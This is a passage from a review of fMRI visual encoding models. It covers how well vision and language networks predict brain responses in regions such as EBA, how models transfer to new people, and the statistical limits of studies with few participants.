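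The correlation of 0.81 is imprecise because it comes from only 13 people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.94. The scores have no noise ceiling, because no one saw the film twice. Gaze should matter less in NSD, where participants had to keep their eyes on a central dot, though some may have done this better than others.

### How EBA can be well predicted and still vary between people

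EBA is among the best-predicted regions in all eight people, but Dai, Yao and colleagues (2025) reported in *MindAligner* that it is also one of the more variable. They built a system that reconstructs the pictures people see from their brain responses. To use it on a new person, they learn weights that convert that person's voxel responses into those of someone the system was already trained on. From these weights, they concluded that early visual cortex is similar across people, while higher areas, including EBA, FFA, PPA and OPA, vary more.

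The two findings are compatible because an encoding model is fitted separately to each person. For example, two people might each have two EBA voxels. In the first person, voxel 1 responds to hands and voxel 2 to whole bodies, and in the second person it is the other way round. If a network has features for both hands and bodies, ridge regression finds the right weights for each voxel, and the model predicts both people perfectly. But if hands and whole bodies appear independently in the photographs, voxel 1 in one person is uncorrelated with voxel 1 in the other.

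Fitting each person separately can hide real differences in preference in the same way. If every EBA voxel responded to hands in one person and to whole bodies in another, the same network could still predict both people's responses. A high score in EBA for everyone therefore doesn't show that everyone's EBA responds to the same things.

Gokce and colleagues fitted an attention readout that did better on NSD when all the people shared its attention step. They suggest that much of the mapping from image to brain is common to everyone, and that the layers specific to each person capture differences in anatomy and measurement.

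Dai and colleagues' conclusion also depends on how they measure variability. They call their measure transfer quantity. For voxel i in the new person's brain it is

TQ_i = Σ_j |M_ij|

where M_ij is the weight that links this voxel to voxel j in the known person's brain. They interpret a high value as a sign that the two brains differ more at that point.

A few simple cases show that the interpretation is doubtful:

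- If two brains are identical and each voxel predicts only its counterpart, every voxel has a transfer quantity of 1.
- If hands and bodies swap places, as in the example above, every voxel still has a transfer quantity of 1.
- If a voxel's signal has no equivalent in the other brain, its best weights are all zero, and so is its transfer quantity.
- If a voxel has one counterpart in the first brain and three equally responsive ones in the second, its transfer quantity is 3.

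Dai and colleagues' measure shows how much a voxel contributes to the predicted responses of the other brain, not how much the two brains differ. They also trained the weights partly to make the reconstructed pictures accurate, which could favour voxels that carry information about a picture's content. Many of those voxels are in higher areas.

They found nearly the same map of transfer quantity with one hour of scanning as with the full dataset, so the map is stable, but that doesn't help us interpret it. Better support for their conclusion comes from Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, who compared people directly and found the strongest agreement in early visual cortex. Higher areas probably do vary more between people, but it is hard to tell from transfer quantity how much more.

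### Differences between brains and differences in judgment

If encoding models capture real differences between people, those differences might show up in how people see pictures. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, tested this with the eight NSD participants. Each had spent up to 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs inside a circle, placing similar ones close together. The distances between photographs give a similarity judgment for each of the 4,950 pairs.

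For each person, Chong and colleagues then measured the similarity between the brain's responses to the two photographs in each pair, and did the same with the responses predicted by that person's own encoding model. This model, from Chen and colleagues, takes a position in the brain as an input. The brain responses agreed only weakly with the judgments, with an average correlation of 0.146. The encoding models agreed slightly better, at 0.198, and were better in all eight people. This is probably because a model's predictions contain less noise than a scan, as Chong and colleagues also suggest.

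The next step was to ask which people resemble one another. Eight people make 28 pairs. For each pair of people, Chong and colleagues calculated how well their judgments agreed, how well their measured brain responses agreed, and how well their encoding models agreed. Then they compared these three sets of 28 numbers:

| Comparison across the 28 pairs of people | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding models and measured responses | 0.82 | 0.008 |
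| Judgments and measured responses | −0.19 | 0.345 |
| Judgments and encoding models | −0.03 | 0.890 |

The personal encoding models preserve the differences between brains even on photographs they weren't trained on, so the differences aren't just chance fluctuations in the training data. But people with similar brain responses did not tend to make similar judgments.

The differences between brains may still be related to perception. Even if the 28 pairs were independent, the true correlation between judgments and encoding models could lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.35. The real uncertainty is larger because each person belongs to seven pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Some of the differences between brains may also reflect data quality. Two people with clean signals will tend to have more similar measured responses than two people with noisy ones, and there is no reason for this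 to affect how they arrange photographs. Chong and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Charest and colleagues that found a link between individual brain responses and perceived similarity.

Chong and colleagues then used the judgments to retrain the encoding models. They started from DreamSim, a network that predicts how similar two images look to people in general, and adjusted a copy to each participant. They trained each person's encoding model to agree with either the general or the personal version, while keeping its predictions of brain responses close to the original ones.

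With the general version, the average correlation with the person's own judgments rose from 0.19 to 0.29, but the models still didn't reflect which people judge alike (−0.10). With the personal version, the correlation rose to 0.38 and the models did reflect which people judge alike (0.51), though this information about individual perception came from the judgments, not the scans. These models also no longer matched which brains respond alike, and their accuracy in predicting voxels fell by 9 percent on average.

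### What a test on four or eight people can show

Several of Chong and colleagues' results have a p-value of 0.008, the smallest their test can give with eight people.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference between two models' scores in each person and ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction. It then adds up the ranks separately for the people in whom each model scores higher, and the smaller sum is W. If the same model scores higher in all eight people, W is 0. When there is no real difference, either model is equally likely to score higher in each person, so the probability that the same model scores higher in all eight is 2/2⁸, or 0.0078.

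When Chong and colleagues compared the original encoding models with those retrained on the general version of DreamSim, W was 2 and p was 0.023. A W of 2 means that one person's difference went in the opposite direction from the other seven and was the second smallest in size of the eight.

| Number of people | Smallest possible two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
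| 8 | 0.0078 |

With only the four people who finished NSD, the signed-rank test cannot give a p below the usual threshold of 0.05, however large and consistent the difference is. With region attention, DINOv2 scores higher than ResNet-50 in all four people studied by Adeli and colleagues, by 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04, and the test gives a p of 0.125. A paired t-test on the same differences gives about 0.005 because it assumes that they follow a bell curve across people, but four people are too few to check that assumption.

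Tests that use something other than people as the sample produce much smaller p-values. Wasserman and colleagues predicted each NSD participant's responses from each of the others, which makes 56 combinations, and report p-values below 0.00001 for some comparisons. Their test treats the 56 as separate pieces of evidence, but they come from only eight people. Each person takes part in 14 combinations, so if subject 8 has noisy data, all 14 are affected. Tests across thousands of voxels or images have the same limitation, as do correlations across networks like those Yu and colleagues report. Small p-values from these tests make a result more certain for the people scanned, but not for anyone else.

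Chance patterns are also easy to find in small groups. Dai and colleagues use 15,724 voxels for subject 1, 14,278 for subject 2, 13,039 for subject 5 and 12,682 for subject 7. The subjects' ridge scores in Adeli and colleagues' results follow the same order. People with more visual cortex may be easier to predict, but any unrelated measurement has a 1 in 24 chance of putting four people in that order, and researchers can look at many measurements.

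### These people and people in general

The claim that DINOv2 predicts visual cortex better than ResNet-50 does in these four people is different from the claim that it does so in people generally. NSD has a large amount of data per person, which gives strong support to claims about these four. Each person serves as a separate experiment, so a result that appears in all of them has been replicated several times.

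The precision of claims about the whole population depends on the number of people measured. If Adeli and colleagues' four people were a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for the population's average ridge score would run from 0.36 to 0.62. The standard deviation between people, estimated at 0.08, is even less certain, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.31.

The calculation is easier for results that are either present or absent in each person, such as high scores around EBA. If a share q of all people show the result, the chance that eight people picked at random all show it is q⁸, which falls below 5 percent when q is less than about 0.69. Finding the result in all eight people is therefore good evidence that more than two thirds of people show it, but it can't show that everyone does. If only four people are tested and all four show the result, the same calculation supports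 a share of more than about 47 percent.

These calculations assume random sampling, but researchers usually select people who give good data, as Allen and colleagues did when they chose the NSD participants. Gözükara and colleagues dropped two of 15 people because of poor eye-tracking data, and Gokce and colleagues excluded people with noisy signals from one of their EEG datasets. Selecting people this way makes sense for studying how well a network can match a brain, but it probably makes the scores higher and the people more alike than in a random group. Scanning the same eight people for longer would make each person's score more precise but would not change the 69 percent limit.

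## Predicting the responses of a new person

When researchers write that an encoding model generalizes across people, they may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What researchers fit on the new person | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe works again | A whole new readout, on thousands of that person's responses | A good score on held-out images in each person |
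| The model transfers unchanged | Nothing | A good score on new images in someone whose responses played no part in fitting the model or choosing its settings |
| The model transfers with a little data | A few numbers, on perhaps 100 images | A better score than a model fitted from scratch on the same images, and than a model that uses no data from that person |

Adeli and colleagues' scores for four people support only the claim that the same recipe works when repeated for each person. This is the weakest of the three claims because only the backbone and the procedure carry over from one person to the next, and the recipe can succeed even where two people's regions respond to different things. The recipe also needs about 30 hours of scanning per person, which few studies can collect.

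Two brains have different numbers of voxels in different places, so the weights for voxel 500 in one person are useless for voxel 500 in another. Refitting the model for each person avoids this problem, but a transferable model has to solve it, and the methods differ mainly in how they do so.

### Averaging over a region

The simplest way to predict a new person's responses is to predict the average response of each region instead of individual voxels. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021), Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues scanned four people for about ten hours each and showed each person the same 185 photographs at least 20 times. They used a localiser to find FFA, PPA and EBA in each person, then averaged the voxels of each region into one number per photograph. They fitted a regression from ResNet-50 features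 to these numbers, separately for the left and right hemispheres.

The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured responses to photographs left out of the fitting, averaged over the six regions and not corrected for noise.

| Fitted on | Tested on | r |
|---|---|---|
| One person | The same person | 0.83 |
| Three people, pooled | The fourth person | 0.82 |
| One person | Another person | 0.79 |

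Prediction accuracy was 0.01 to 0.04 lower for a new person, without any refitting. This is good evidence of direct transfer, but the target was easy to predict because averaging over a region removes differences in how its voxels are arranged, and 20 showings remove most of the noise.

The task was also easier because the photographs included faces, bodies, scenes and other objects, and a model could get a high correlation just by telling a region's preferred category from the rest. Ordinary people's ratings of how well each picture represented that category already correlated with the responses at 0.64. When Ratan Murty and colleagues tested a model of the four people's average response on one category at a time, the correlation averaged 0.56.

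### Matching voxels by position

To predict single voxels, researchers can warp every brain onto a standard template and assume that voxels in the same position have the same function. Chen and colleagues use this idea in a model that takes brain position as an input. They trained one model on each of NSD subjects 1, 2 and 5, then adjusted all three using a small set of images from subject 7. They combined the three predictions with a separate regression for each voxel.

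| Images from subject 7 | Scanning time | Trained from scratch | Trained on others first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 minutes | 0.076 | 0.114 |
| 200 | 40 minutes | 0.180 | 0.227 |
| 800 | 160 minutes | 0.220 | 0.251 |
| About 9,000 | About 30 hours | 0.269 | |

The scores are raw correlations for subject 7's median voxel. The model pretrained on other people's data did slightly better with 200 images than a model trained from scratch did with 800, so pretraining saved about two hours of scanning.

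Position matters to this result. When the researchers shifted the coordinates so that the two brains no longer lined up, a model trained on subject 1 failed to adapt to subject 7's EBA and V1 from a few images, though it slowly recovered with more.

Chen and colleagues also write that 200 images were enough to beat the model trained on all of subject 7's data. This holds for some measures of how well a decoder can reconstruct the viewed pictures from the predicted responses, but not for the accuracy of the responses themselves. There, the regression fitted to 200 images scored 0.227 and the model trained on all the data scored 0.269. A plain average of the three adjusted models scored 0.253, also better than the regression. The researchers still prefer the regression because the average blurs what is particular to the person, and pictures decoded from it resemble the originals less.

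### Matching voxels by what they respond to

Position is a poor guide when two people's voxels have different preferences in the same place. Functional alignment instead matches voxels by their responses. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) names hyperalignment as the most prominent version. Suppose two people have seen the same images, and X_old and X_new hold their responses, with one row per image and one column per voxel. In the simplest case, with equal numbers of voxels, hyperalignment looks for the rotation or reflection R that minimizes

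‖X_new R − X_old‖²

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition X_newᵀX_old = UΣVᵀ. Multiplying the old person's model predictions for an image by Rᵀ then gives predictions for the new person. If the positions of hand and body voxels are swapped between the two people, R swaps them back, whereas matching voxels by position would predict both wrongly.

The drawback is that both people have to see the same images. Wasserman and colleagues' learned mapping does not require this.

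Much of the evidence on left-out people comes from decoding. *Aligning brain functions boosts the decoding of visual semantics in novel subjects* (2023) found that, with alignment, 30 minutes of data from a left-out person gave the accuracy that would otherwise take about 100 minutes. But when there was a lot of data, a decoder fitted to the person alone was sometimes better. *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding* (2026) also reports better decoding in left-out people, using a faster alignment method. These results suggest that alignment would help encoding models too, but a decoder can succeed by pooling many voxels even if each one is only roughly aligned.

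### Sharing part of the readout

Another way is to split the readout into a shared part and a part for each person. In the attention readout of Gokce and colleagues, the shared part has 16 learned queries, each of which collects information from the image's patches into a vector of 384 numbers. A linear head for each person and region then predicts voxel responses from these vectors.

The shared readout did better than separate ridge regressions on NSD (0.724 against 0.693, in normalized correlations) and, by about the same margin, on the THINGS fMRI data (0.487 against 0.458). Sharing also improved a simpler nonlinear readout of averaged patch tokens, from 0.625 to 0.658 on NSD. Separate ridge regressions did better on the MEG recordings and one of the two EEG datasets.

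These gains don't show that the model generalizes to a new person, although they are often taken as evidence that it does. Everyone in the test set was also in the training set, and only the images were new. The head also has 6,144 weights per voxel if it uses all 16 vectors, which is a lot to fit from an hour of scanning. A proper test would freeze the shared step, fit a head for a new person on a few hundred images, and compare it with ridge regression on the same images.

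The Universal Brain Encoder, which Beliy and colleagues introduced in 2024, shrinks the part of the model that is specific to each person. Each voxel has its own learned vector, which determines what information it takes from DINOv2's features, and all voxels in all people share the remaining weights. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) describes the model as needing only minimal fine-tuning for a new person.

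*MultiFlow* (2026) goes further and fits nothing on the new person. It trains a model on three people and predicts a fourth by averaging the model heads fitted to those three. The researchers report that their model loses less accuracy on an unseen person than earlier models do, but they warn against taking this as evidence that everyone shares the same representation.

### Combining other people's models

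Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized visual encoding model construction with small data*, kept the personal part to eight numbers. They took each of the eight NSD participants in turn as the new person and predicted that person's average response in a region from the other seven people's models:

ŷ_new(x) = b + Σ_k a_k ŷ_k(x)

Here ŷ_k(x) is the prediction of person k's model for image x. The constant b and the seven weights a_k come from an ordinary regression on the new person's images. A few hundred images are plenty to estimate these eight numbers, whereas a full readout has thousands of weights.

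They compared this combination with a model trained on 20,000 or more of the new person's own responses. For region averages, that model's raw correlations averaged 0.46 in EBA, 0.53 in FFA-1 (the rear part of the fusiform face area), 0.61 in the lower part of V1 and 0.62 in PPA. With more than 100 images, the combination was not significantly worse than that model in any region. A model trained from scratch on 300 images, about an hour of scanning, was significantly worse in all of them.

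Eight people are too few to show that the two are equal. A bigger problem for the method is that a simple average of the other seven models, which used no data from the new person, did about as well, so the new images added little to accuracy.

They did make the predictions more personal. Gu and colleagues checked this by correlating the similarity of people's measured responses with the similarity of their predicted responses across all pairs of people, much as Chong and colleagues did.

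| Model of the new person | Accuracy | Match with real differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Own data, 20,000 or more responses | High | 0.61 |
| Own data, small sample, from scratch | Low | 0.52 |
| Weighted combination of other people's models | High | 0.34 |
| Simple average of other people's models | High | About 0 |

The simple average loses most of the differences between people because it makes nearly the same prediction for everyone. The weighted combination preserves more of them, but still less than an inaccurate model fitted from scratch. The average is enough for predicting how a typical EBA responds, and it requires no new scanning. Studying how one person's EBA differs from other people's requires that person's own data. A model's accuracy score doesn't measure whether it has kept these differences.

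### Learning from examples

*Meta-Learning an In-Context Transformer Model of Human Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) introduces BraInCoRL, which replaces the regression with a transformer. For each voxel of the new person, the transformer receives 100 examples, each made of an image's features and the voxel's response to that image. It outputs one weight per feature, and the weighted sum of a new image's features is the predicted response.

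Ridge regression also computes weights from examples, but it assumes that all weights should be small. BraInCoRL has instead learned from other people's voxels which sets of weights are likely. It handles each voxel separately, so it doesn't require matching one brain to another or showing two people the same images.

The researchers trained the transformer in three stages:

1. They invented a large number of voxels with made-up weights, added noise to their responses, and trained the transformer to recover the responses.
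2. They varied the number of examples between 30 and 500, so that the transformer could work with however many a new person provides.
3. They trained it on real responses from three NSD participants, each to about 9,000 images that nobody else had seen.

They then tested it on a participant whose data was not used in training, using the photographs shared by all eight participants. The table gives the share of variance explained with CLIP features, averaged over the eight participants' published scores and not divided by a noise ceiling. The anatomical average projects other people's average response onto the new brain by position.

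| Regions selective for | Ridge, 100 images | Anatomical average | BraInCoRL, 100 images | Own model, 9,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Places | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Faces | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Food | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Words | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

With 100 images, BraInCoRL explained about 85 percent as much variance in body regions as a model fitted to 9,000 images, while ridge regression explained about half as much. Showing 100 images three times each takes about 20 minutes in the scanner. BraInCoRL did worst in word regions, at about 64 percent on the same comparison. The researchers suggest that these regions differ more between people because they develop through each person's experience of reading.

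The anatomical average beats ridge regression everywhere except in body regions and equals BraInCoRL in food regions. But its scores for subjects 1 and 2 are identical with every backbone, which suggests that it relies on other people's measured responses to the test photographs. If so, it can't predict the response to a picture that nobody has seen in a scanner.

For each kind of region, 100 pictures that closely matched its preferred category gave worse predictions than 100 pictures picked at random. A person with only 20 minutes should therefore see a varied set of pictures.

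### Putting the predicted images in the scanner

A harder test is to use a model to choose pictures that should drive a region strongly, then show them to new people. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, did this for FFA-1, EBA and VWFA-1, a word region. They averaged the models of the eight NSD participants into one group model and ran it on 72,000 photographs, each of which only one participant had seen. For each region, they kept the 40 photographs with the highest predicted responses and the 40 with predicted responses closest to average. They then used an image generator to make two more sets of 40 pictures for each region, one intended to produce the highest predicted responses and the other average ones.

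Six new people saw all 480 pictures in a 3-tesla scanner. In all three regions, both photographs and generated images with high predicted responses produced significantly stronger responses than those with average predicted responses. Photographs and generated images worked equally well for FFA-1 and EBA. Photographs worked better for the word region, probably because the generator drew objects that usually carry text, such as bottles and watches, without readable writing.

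The group model's predictions transferred directly to new people and a different scanner, and they were made before the measurements. The success is fairly coarse, however, because the model only had to distinguish pictures that evoke a strong response from ordinary ones. Anyone who knows that EBA prefers bodies could have picked out photographs of people playing sport, and the study has no comparison with hand-picked pictures to show how much the model adds.

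The effect was larger in people whose responses the group model predicted more accurately. Gu and colleagues measured it with Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses to the two sets divided by the spread within them. Across people and regions, d and accuracy had moderate to strong positive correlations. But the two measures overlap, because the researchers calculated accuracy from responses in the same session, including responses to the strong and average pictures themselves. For two equally large sets, a model that did nothing except tell them apart would have an accuracy of

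r = d / √(d² + 4)

so a d of 1 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.45 and a d of 2 to 0.71. A noisier signal also lowers both measures. The link is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a better model gives more control. Accuracy measured on separate images would make a cleaner test.

In a second session, the researchers tested whether personal models would do better. They built one for each person's FFA-1 by combining the NSD models with weights fitted on the first session, and used it to choose and generate new pictures. In FFA-1, pictures made for a person worked no better than the group's pictures (a difference of −0.002 in normalized response) and not significantly better than pictures made for someone else (0.074, p = 0.44). In three face regions further forward, pictures generated for a person worked better than those generated for other people, by 0.11 to 0.18, although they were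 designed for FFA-1. Personal photographs gave no significant gain in any face region.

So the personal models made little difference in the region they were built for. This fits the earlier finding that the weighted combination is barely more accurate than a plain average.

### New people in the same experiment

Most of these tests hold out one of the eight NSD participants. Only the brain is new, because the held-out person shared the others' scanner, memory task, picture collection and selection for clean data. A model could therefore rely on any regularity that comes from the experiment, such as the smoothing in the response estimates, and still appear to have learned something about people in general. The image counts also leave out some of the data used from the new person. To score BraInCoRL, for example, the researchers used each person's localiser scan to find the regions and their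 responses to repeated images to pick reliable voxels.

A few studies have tested models from one experiment on data from another. Gu and colleagues applied the NSD models to six new people scanned at 3 tesla, with a different voxel size and some generated pictures. In EBA and PPA, both the weighted combination and the simple average beat models trained from scratch, though accuracy was somewhat lower than within NSD. BraInCoRL, trained on four NSD participants, beat ridge regression at every number of examples in BOLD5000, which used other people, a 3-tesla scanner, larger voxels and longer gaps between pictures. This is the best evidence so far that voxel-level transfer from a few images works outside NSD.

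The largest test used films and speech instead of photographs. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained a model called TRIBE v2 on 25 people and tested it on 695 others from four separate datasets. Without refitting, the model predicted the group's average response better than most individuals' own recordings did. In the film data with the cleanest signal, from 176 people, its correlation with the group average was near 0.4, twice that of the median person.

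That comparison favours the model. Averaging over 176 people removes nearly all the noise and most individual differences, while a single recording contains a lot of both. The result shows that the model captures what people have in common, but it is little evidence of how well the model predicts any one person. To test that, the researchers adjusted the model to half of each person's data, at most an hour, and its scores were two to four times those of a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. A stricter baseline would be the unadjusted model's score for that person, since part of the gain comes from what the model had already learned from the first 25 people.

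Decoding studies have gone furthest in holding out whole experiments. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026) left out each of seven fMRI datasets in turn, with all its participants and pictures, and added the other datasets to the training one at a time. Accuracy on the left-out dataset rose overall in all seven cases, by 92 percent for NSD and by 11 percent for the dataset that improved least. Some individual steps lowered accuracy, so adding people from a different experiment doesn't always improve accuracy on a new one.

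## Checking whether a result holds for other models and other images

A result can hold for new people and still depend on the network that supplied the features or on the photographs people saw in the scanner. Researchers test for this by repeating the analysis with other networks or other kinds of pictures. Changing the network usually changes the score only a little, at least among large, well-trained networks, but changing the pictures can change it a lot.

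### Changing one property of a network at a time

DINOv2 outperformed CLIP and ResNet-50 in Adeli and colleagues' results for subject 1, but its training method may not be the reason. The three networks differ in architecture, training task and training images, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, gathered 224 trained networks and compared groups that differed in only one property. They ran more than 1.8 billion regressions and about 50,000 representational similarity analyses. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the brain almost equally well, as did networks trained on images alone and networks trained on images with captions. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect on how well a network predicted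 the brain.

An earlier survey by some of the same researchers, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (2021), also found that architecture mattered little, but that the training task had clear effects. Networks trained to name categories, or trained without labels, predicted responses better than the rest. The later result is consistent with this because it compares only two successful ways of training.

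Conwell, Prince and colleagues found clear differences between the representations of networks that predicted the brain about equally well, and they suspect that the standard ways of linking networks to brains are too flexible to detect them. In *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024), CLIP's layers lined up with the order of the visual areas, while the layers of networks trained to classify or segment images lined up in an unexpected order, even though such networks can reach similar brain scores. A claim such as "late layers fit EBA best" therefore needs checking in each network.

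### More training data and larger networks

Gokce and colleagues tested how scores change as networks get bigger and train on more images. Their eight datasets include three sets of electrode recordings from macaques as well as human fMRI, EEG and MEG. They used the same kind of flattening curve that relates the score to the number of images used to fit a readout, but related the score to the network's own training images, parameters or computing instead. They fitted the curves to one family of networks and checked them on separately published networks, which followed the same curves. In every dataset the score rose and then levelled off. Extra training images helped more than extra parameters.

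Architecture mattered mainly when training data were scarce, which is when ViTs trail. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback loops modelled on the visual system, scored well after very little training, but ViTs could overtake it with enough images. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP scored similarly despite large differences in size and training data. A study of small networks could therefore find that ViTs match the brain poorly while a study of large ones finds no difference, and both could be right.

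The effect of training the networks further on brain recordings did depend on architecture. A small ViT gained the most on nearly every dataset, while ResNet-50 and a small ConvNeXt gained little and sometimes got worse, so testing only ResNet-50 could have missed the benefit. For the ViT, training on one dataset usually raised the score on the others too, even those from a different recording method, but only by up to 0.01 or 0.02. The ViT's accuracy at naming objects fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent.

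For a more controlled comparison, Raugel and colleagues trained their own DINOv3 networks, varying the size while keeping the 1.7 billion training images and the number of training steps the same.

| Version of DINOv3 | Parameters | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

These correlations are low because they are averaged over many voxels that barely respond to pictures and are not corrected for noise. The largest network has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 11 percent higher. Most of the gain is in regions far forward in the brain, while in V1 and V2 size matters only among the smallest networks.

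The evidence that larger models match the brain better is clear only up to a billion parameters, and the trend may not continue beyond that. Raugel and colleagues conclude that the largest networks match the brain best, but they give a final score of about 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter version, lower than any score in the table. That score and those in the table may come from different voxels or training steps, so the 0.09 doesn't prove that the trend reverses.

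They also followed the largest network through training. Its score was 0.03 before training, and it was halfway to its final score after about 2 percent of the training steps. Regions near V1 reached the halfway point early and prefrontal regions much later, and the time taken correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1. So the better of two half-trained networks could differ from region to region.

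Networks trained only on satellite images or cells also predicted people's responses to scenes such as streets better than untrained networks did. The network trained on ordinary photographs scored highest, which agrees with the finding by Conwell, Prince and colleagues that training images matter most.

### Does training on captions help?

CLIP learns from captions, which tend to mention whatever people notice in a picture. Some researchers therefore expect CLIP to match higher visual cortex especially well. Some also take a good match as a sign that language shapes human vision. That claim needs much stronger evidence, because captions can help a network learn whether or not language shapes human vision.

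In *Better models of human high-level visual cortex emerge from natural language supervision*, Wang, Kay and colleagues (2023) fitted encoding models to NSD using CLIP's version of ResNet-50. It explained up to 79 percent of the variance in a voxel's held-out responses, substantially more than a ResNet trained on ImageNet labels. In a 2022 preprint of the work, they found that CLIP's extra explained variance was in higher visual areas. The gain could come from CLIP representing scenes with people better.

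CLIP was also trained on far more images, and more varied ones, so the captions may not explain its advantage. Wang, Kay and colleagues ran comparisons that controlled for this and concluded that captions and large, varied training sets both matter, but captions more. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) interpret the same evidence more cautiously in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*. They point out that CLIP's advantage shrank when the comparison network was trained on the same 15 million images without captions. The remaining advantage was mostly in EBA and the fusiform face area.

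*Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models* (Conwell and three co-authors, 2023) compared networks that Meta had trained with and without captions, using the same architecture and images. It found no evidence that captions improved predictions of brain responses, but they clearly improved predictions of the emotional reactions that people reported to images.

These results can be reconciled, because an average over all of higher visual cortex could hide a small gain confined to EBA and the face areas. Captions nearly always mention people, and about two thirds of the NSD photographs that Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla analysed contain people or animals. So a small benefit of captions in EBA is plausible, but a general benefit is not well supported when the models compared were trained on the same images.

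### Predicting the brain from captions alone

Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, predicted each voxel's response to the NSD photographs using captions people had written for them instead of the images. They ran the captions through MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and used those numbers to make the predictions. The predictions worked across higher visual areas in all three of the main streams that lead out of early visual cortex.

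To find out what the captions contributed, the researchers tested poorer descriptions of the same pictures: a yes-or-no list of the object categories present, only the caption's nouns, only its verbs, and an average of the embeddings of its individual words. The full caption matched the brain better in nearly every comparison, though nouns did about as well in early visual cortex. Scrambling the word order changed MPNet's embeddings very little, with a correlation of 0.91 between the original and scrambled versions. The useful information therefore seems to come from the combination of words and hardly at all from the grammar.

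Vision networks trained to produce MPNet's numbers from the image matched the brain better than many leading networks that had learned from far more data. This is the best result for the side that favours language, but it shows only that caption-like information is a good target for a network, not that the brain gets that information from language.

### The same photographs in monkeys

If language models predict visual cortex only because language has reshaped it, they should fail to predict it in an animal without language. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, tested this with the 1,000 shared NSD photographs. They fitted the same kind of encoding model to responses from the four people who had seen every photograph three times and from six macaques with electrodes in their visual cortex.

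| Recordings | Vision networks trained without captions | Vision networks trained with captions | Language models given captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human higher visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque higher visual cortex | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

The language models predicted higher visual cortex well and early visual cortex badly in both people and monkeys. Those that did better in people also tended to do better in monkeys, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Vision networks trained with captions had no clear advantage in either species.

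The researchers conclude that language models succeed because language reflects the structure of the visible world. A caption that mentions a dog on a beach describes things that a monkey's brain also has to tell apart. Good predictions from captions therefore no longer count as evidence that language affects vision, although it may still do so.

In the table, language models trail vision networks by 0.03 in people but by 0.10 in monkeys, so language might explain some of the difference between the species. To test this, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues divided the explained variance in human higher visual cortex among three predictors: the monkeys' responses, the best vision network and the best language model. The monkeys' responses, together with at least one of the models, accounted for 67 percent, the vision network alone for 18.4 percent and the language model alone for 14.6 percent.

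They argue that if language were what separates the species, it would have to explain more than vision does. That is a reasonable test of whether language is the main difference, but a share of 14.6 percent is compatible with a smaller effect or none. The monkey recordings come from only 394 sites, which can't cover everything the monkeys' visual cortex represents, and they capture the first 150 milliseconds, while fMRI adds up activity over seconds. So some of the "uniquely human" variance may be something the electrodes missed. The language model's small advantage was concentrated towards the front and outer side of visual cortex, particularly in EBA.

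### Evidence from stroke patients

A more direct test is to study people whose connection between vision and language is damaged. Chen, Liu and colleagues studied 33 patients whose strokes had spared the visual cortex on the underside of the brain. They used white matter scans to estimate the condition of the fibres connecting this cortex to six language regions. The patients looked at grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each was normally red.

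For each patient, the researchers measured how well CLIP matched the brain's responses beyond what two other networks could explain, one trained on category labels and the other, MoCo, on images alone. Patients with more intact fibres to the left angular gyrus, a language region towards the back of the brain, had a better match with CLIP (r = 0.41) and a worse match with MoCo (r = −0.51). Fibres to the right angular gyrus showed no such pattern. One would expect these results if the language system influences responses in visual cortex.

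But the evidence is weak. Only one of the six connections gave a significant result in the main regression (p = 0.020), and the researchers didn't correct for testing six. A Bonferroni correction would raise that p to 0.12. When they repeated the test with two networks trained on the same images, one with captions and one without, the correlation for the left side fell to 0.34, against 0.18 for the right. With 33 patients, a gap that size could easily be chance.

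The same study checked CLIP's advantage in people without brain damage, using four datasets. Twenty-six hearing people named objects aloud, 32 deaf people named them in sign language, 33 people judged the colours of fruits and vegetables, and three people took part in THINGS. In all four datasets, CLIP explained something the two other networks did not. But when the researchers used the networks that had learned from the same images, the advantage disappeared in both naming datasets. It remained in THINGS and in the fruit and vegetable data, though in the latter it was in a different place from before.

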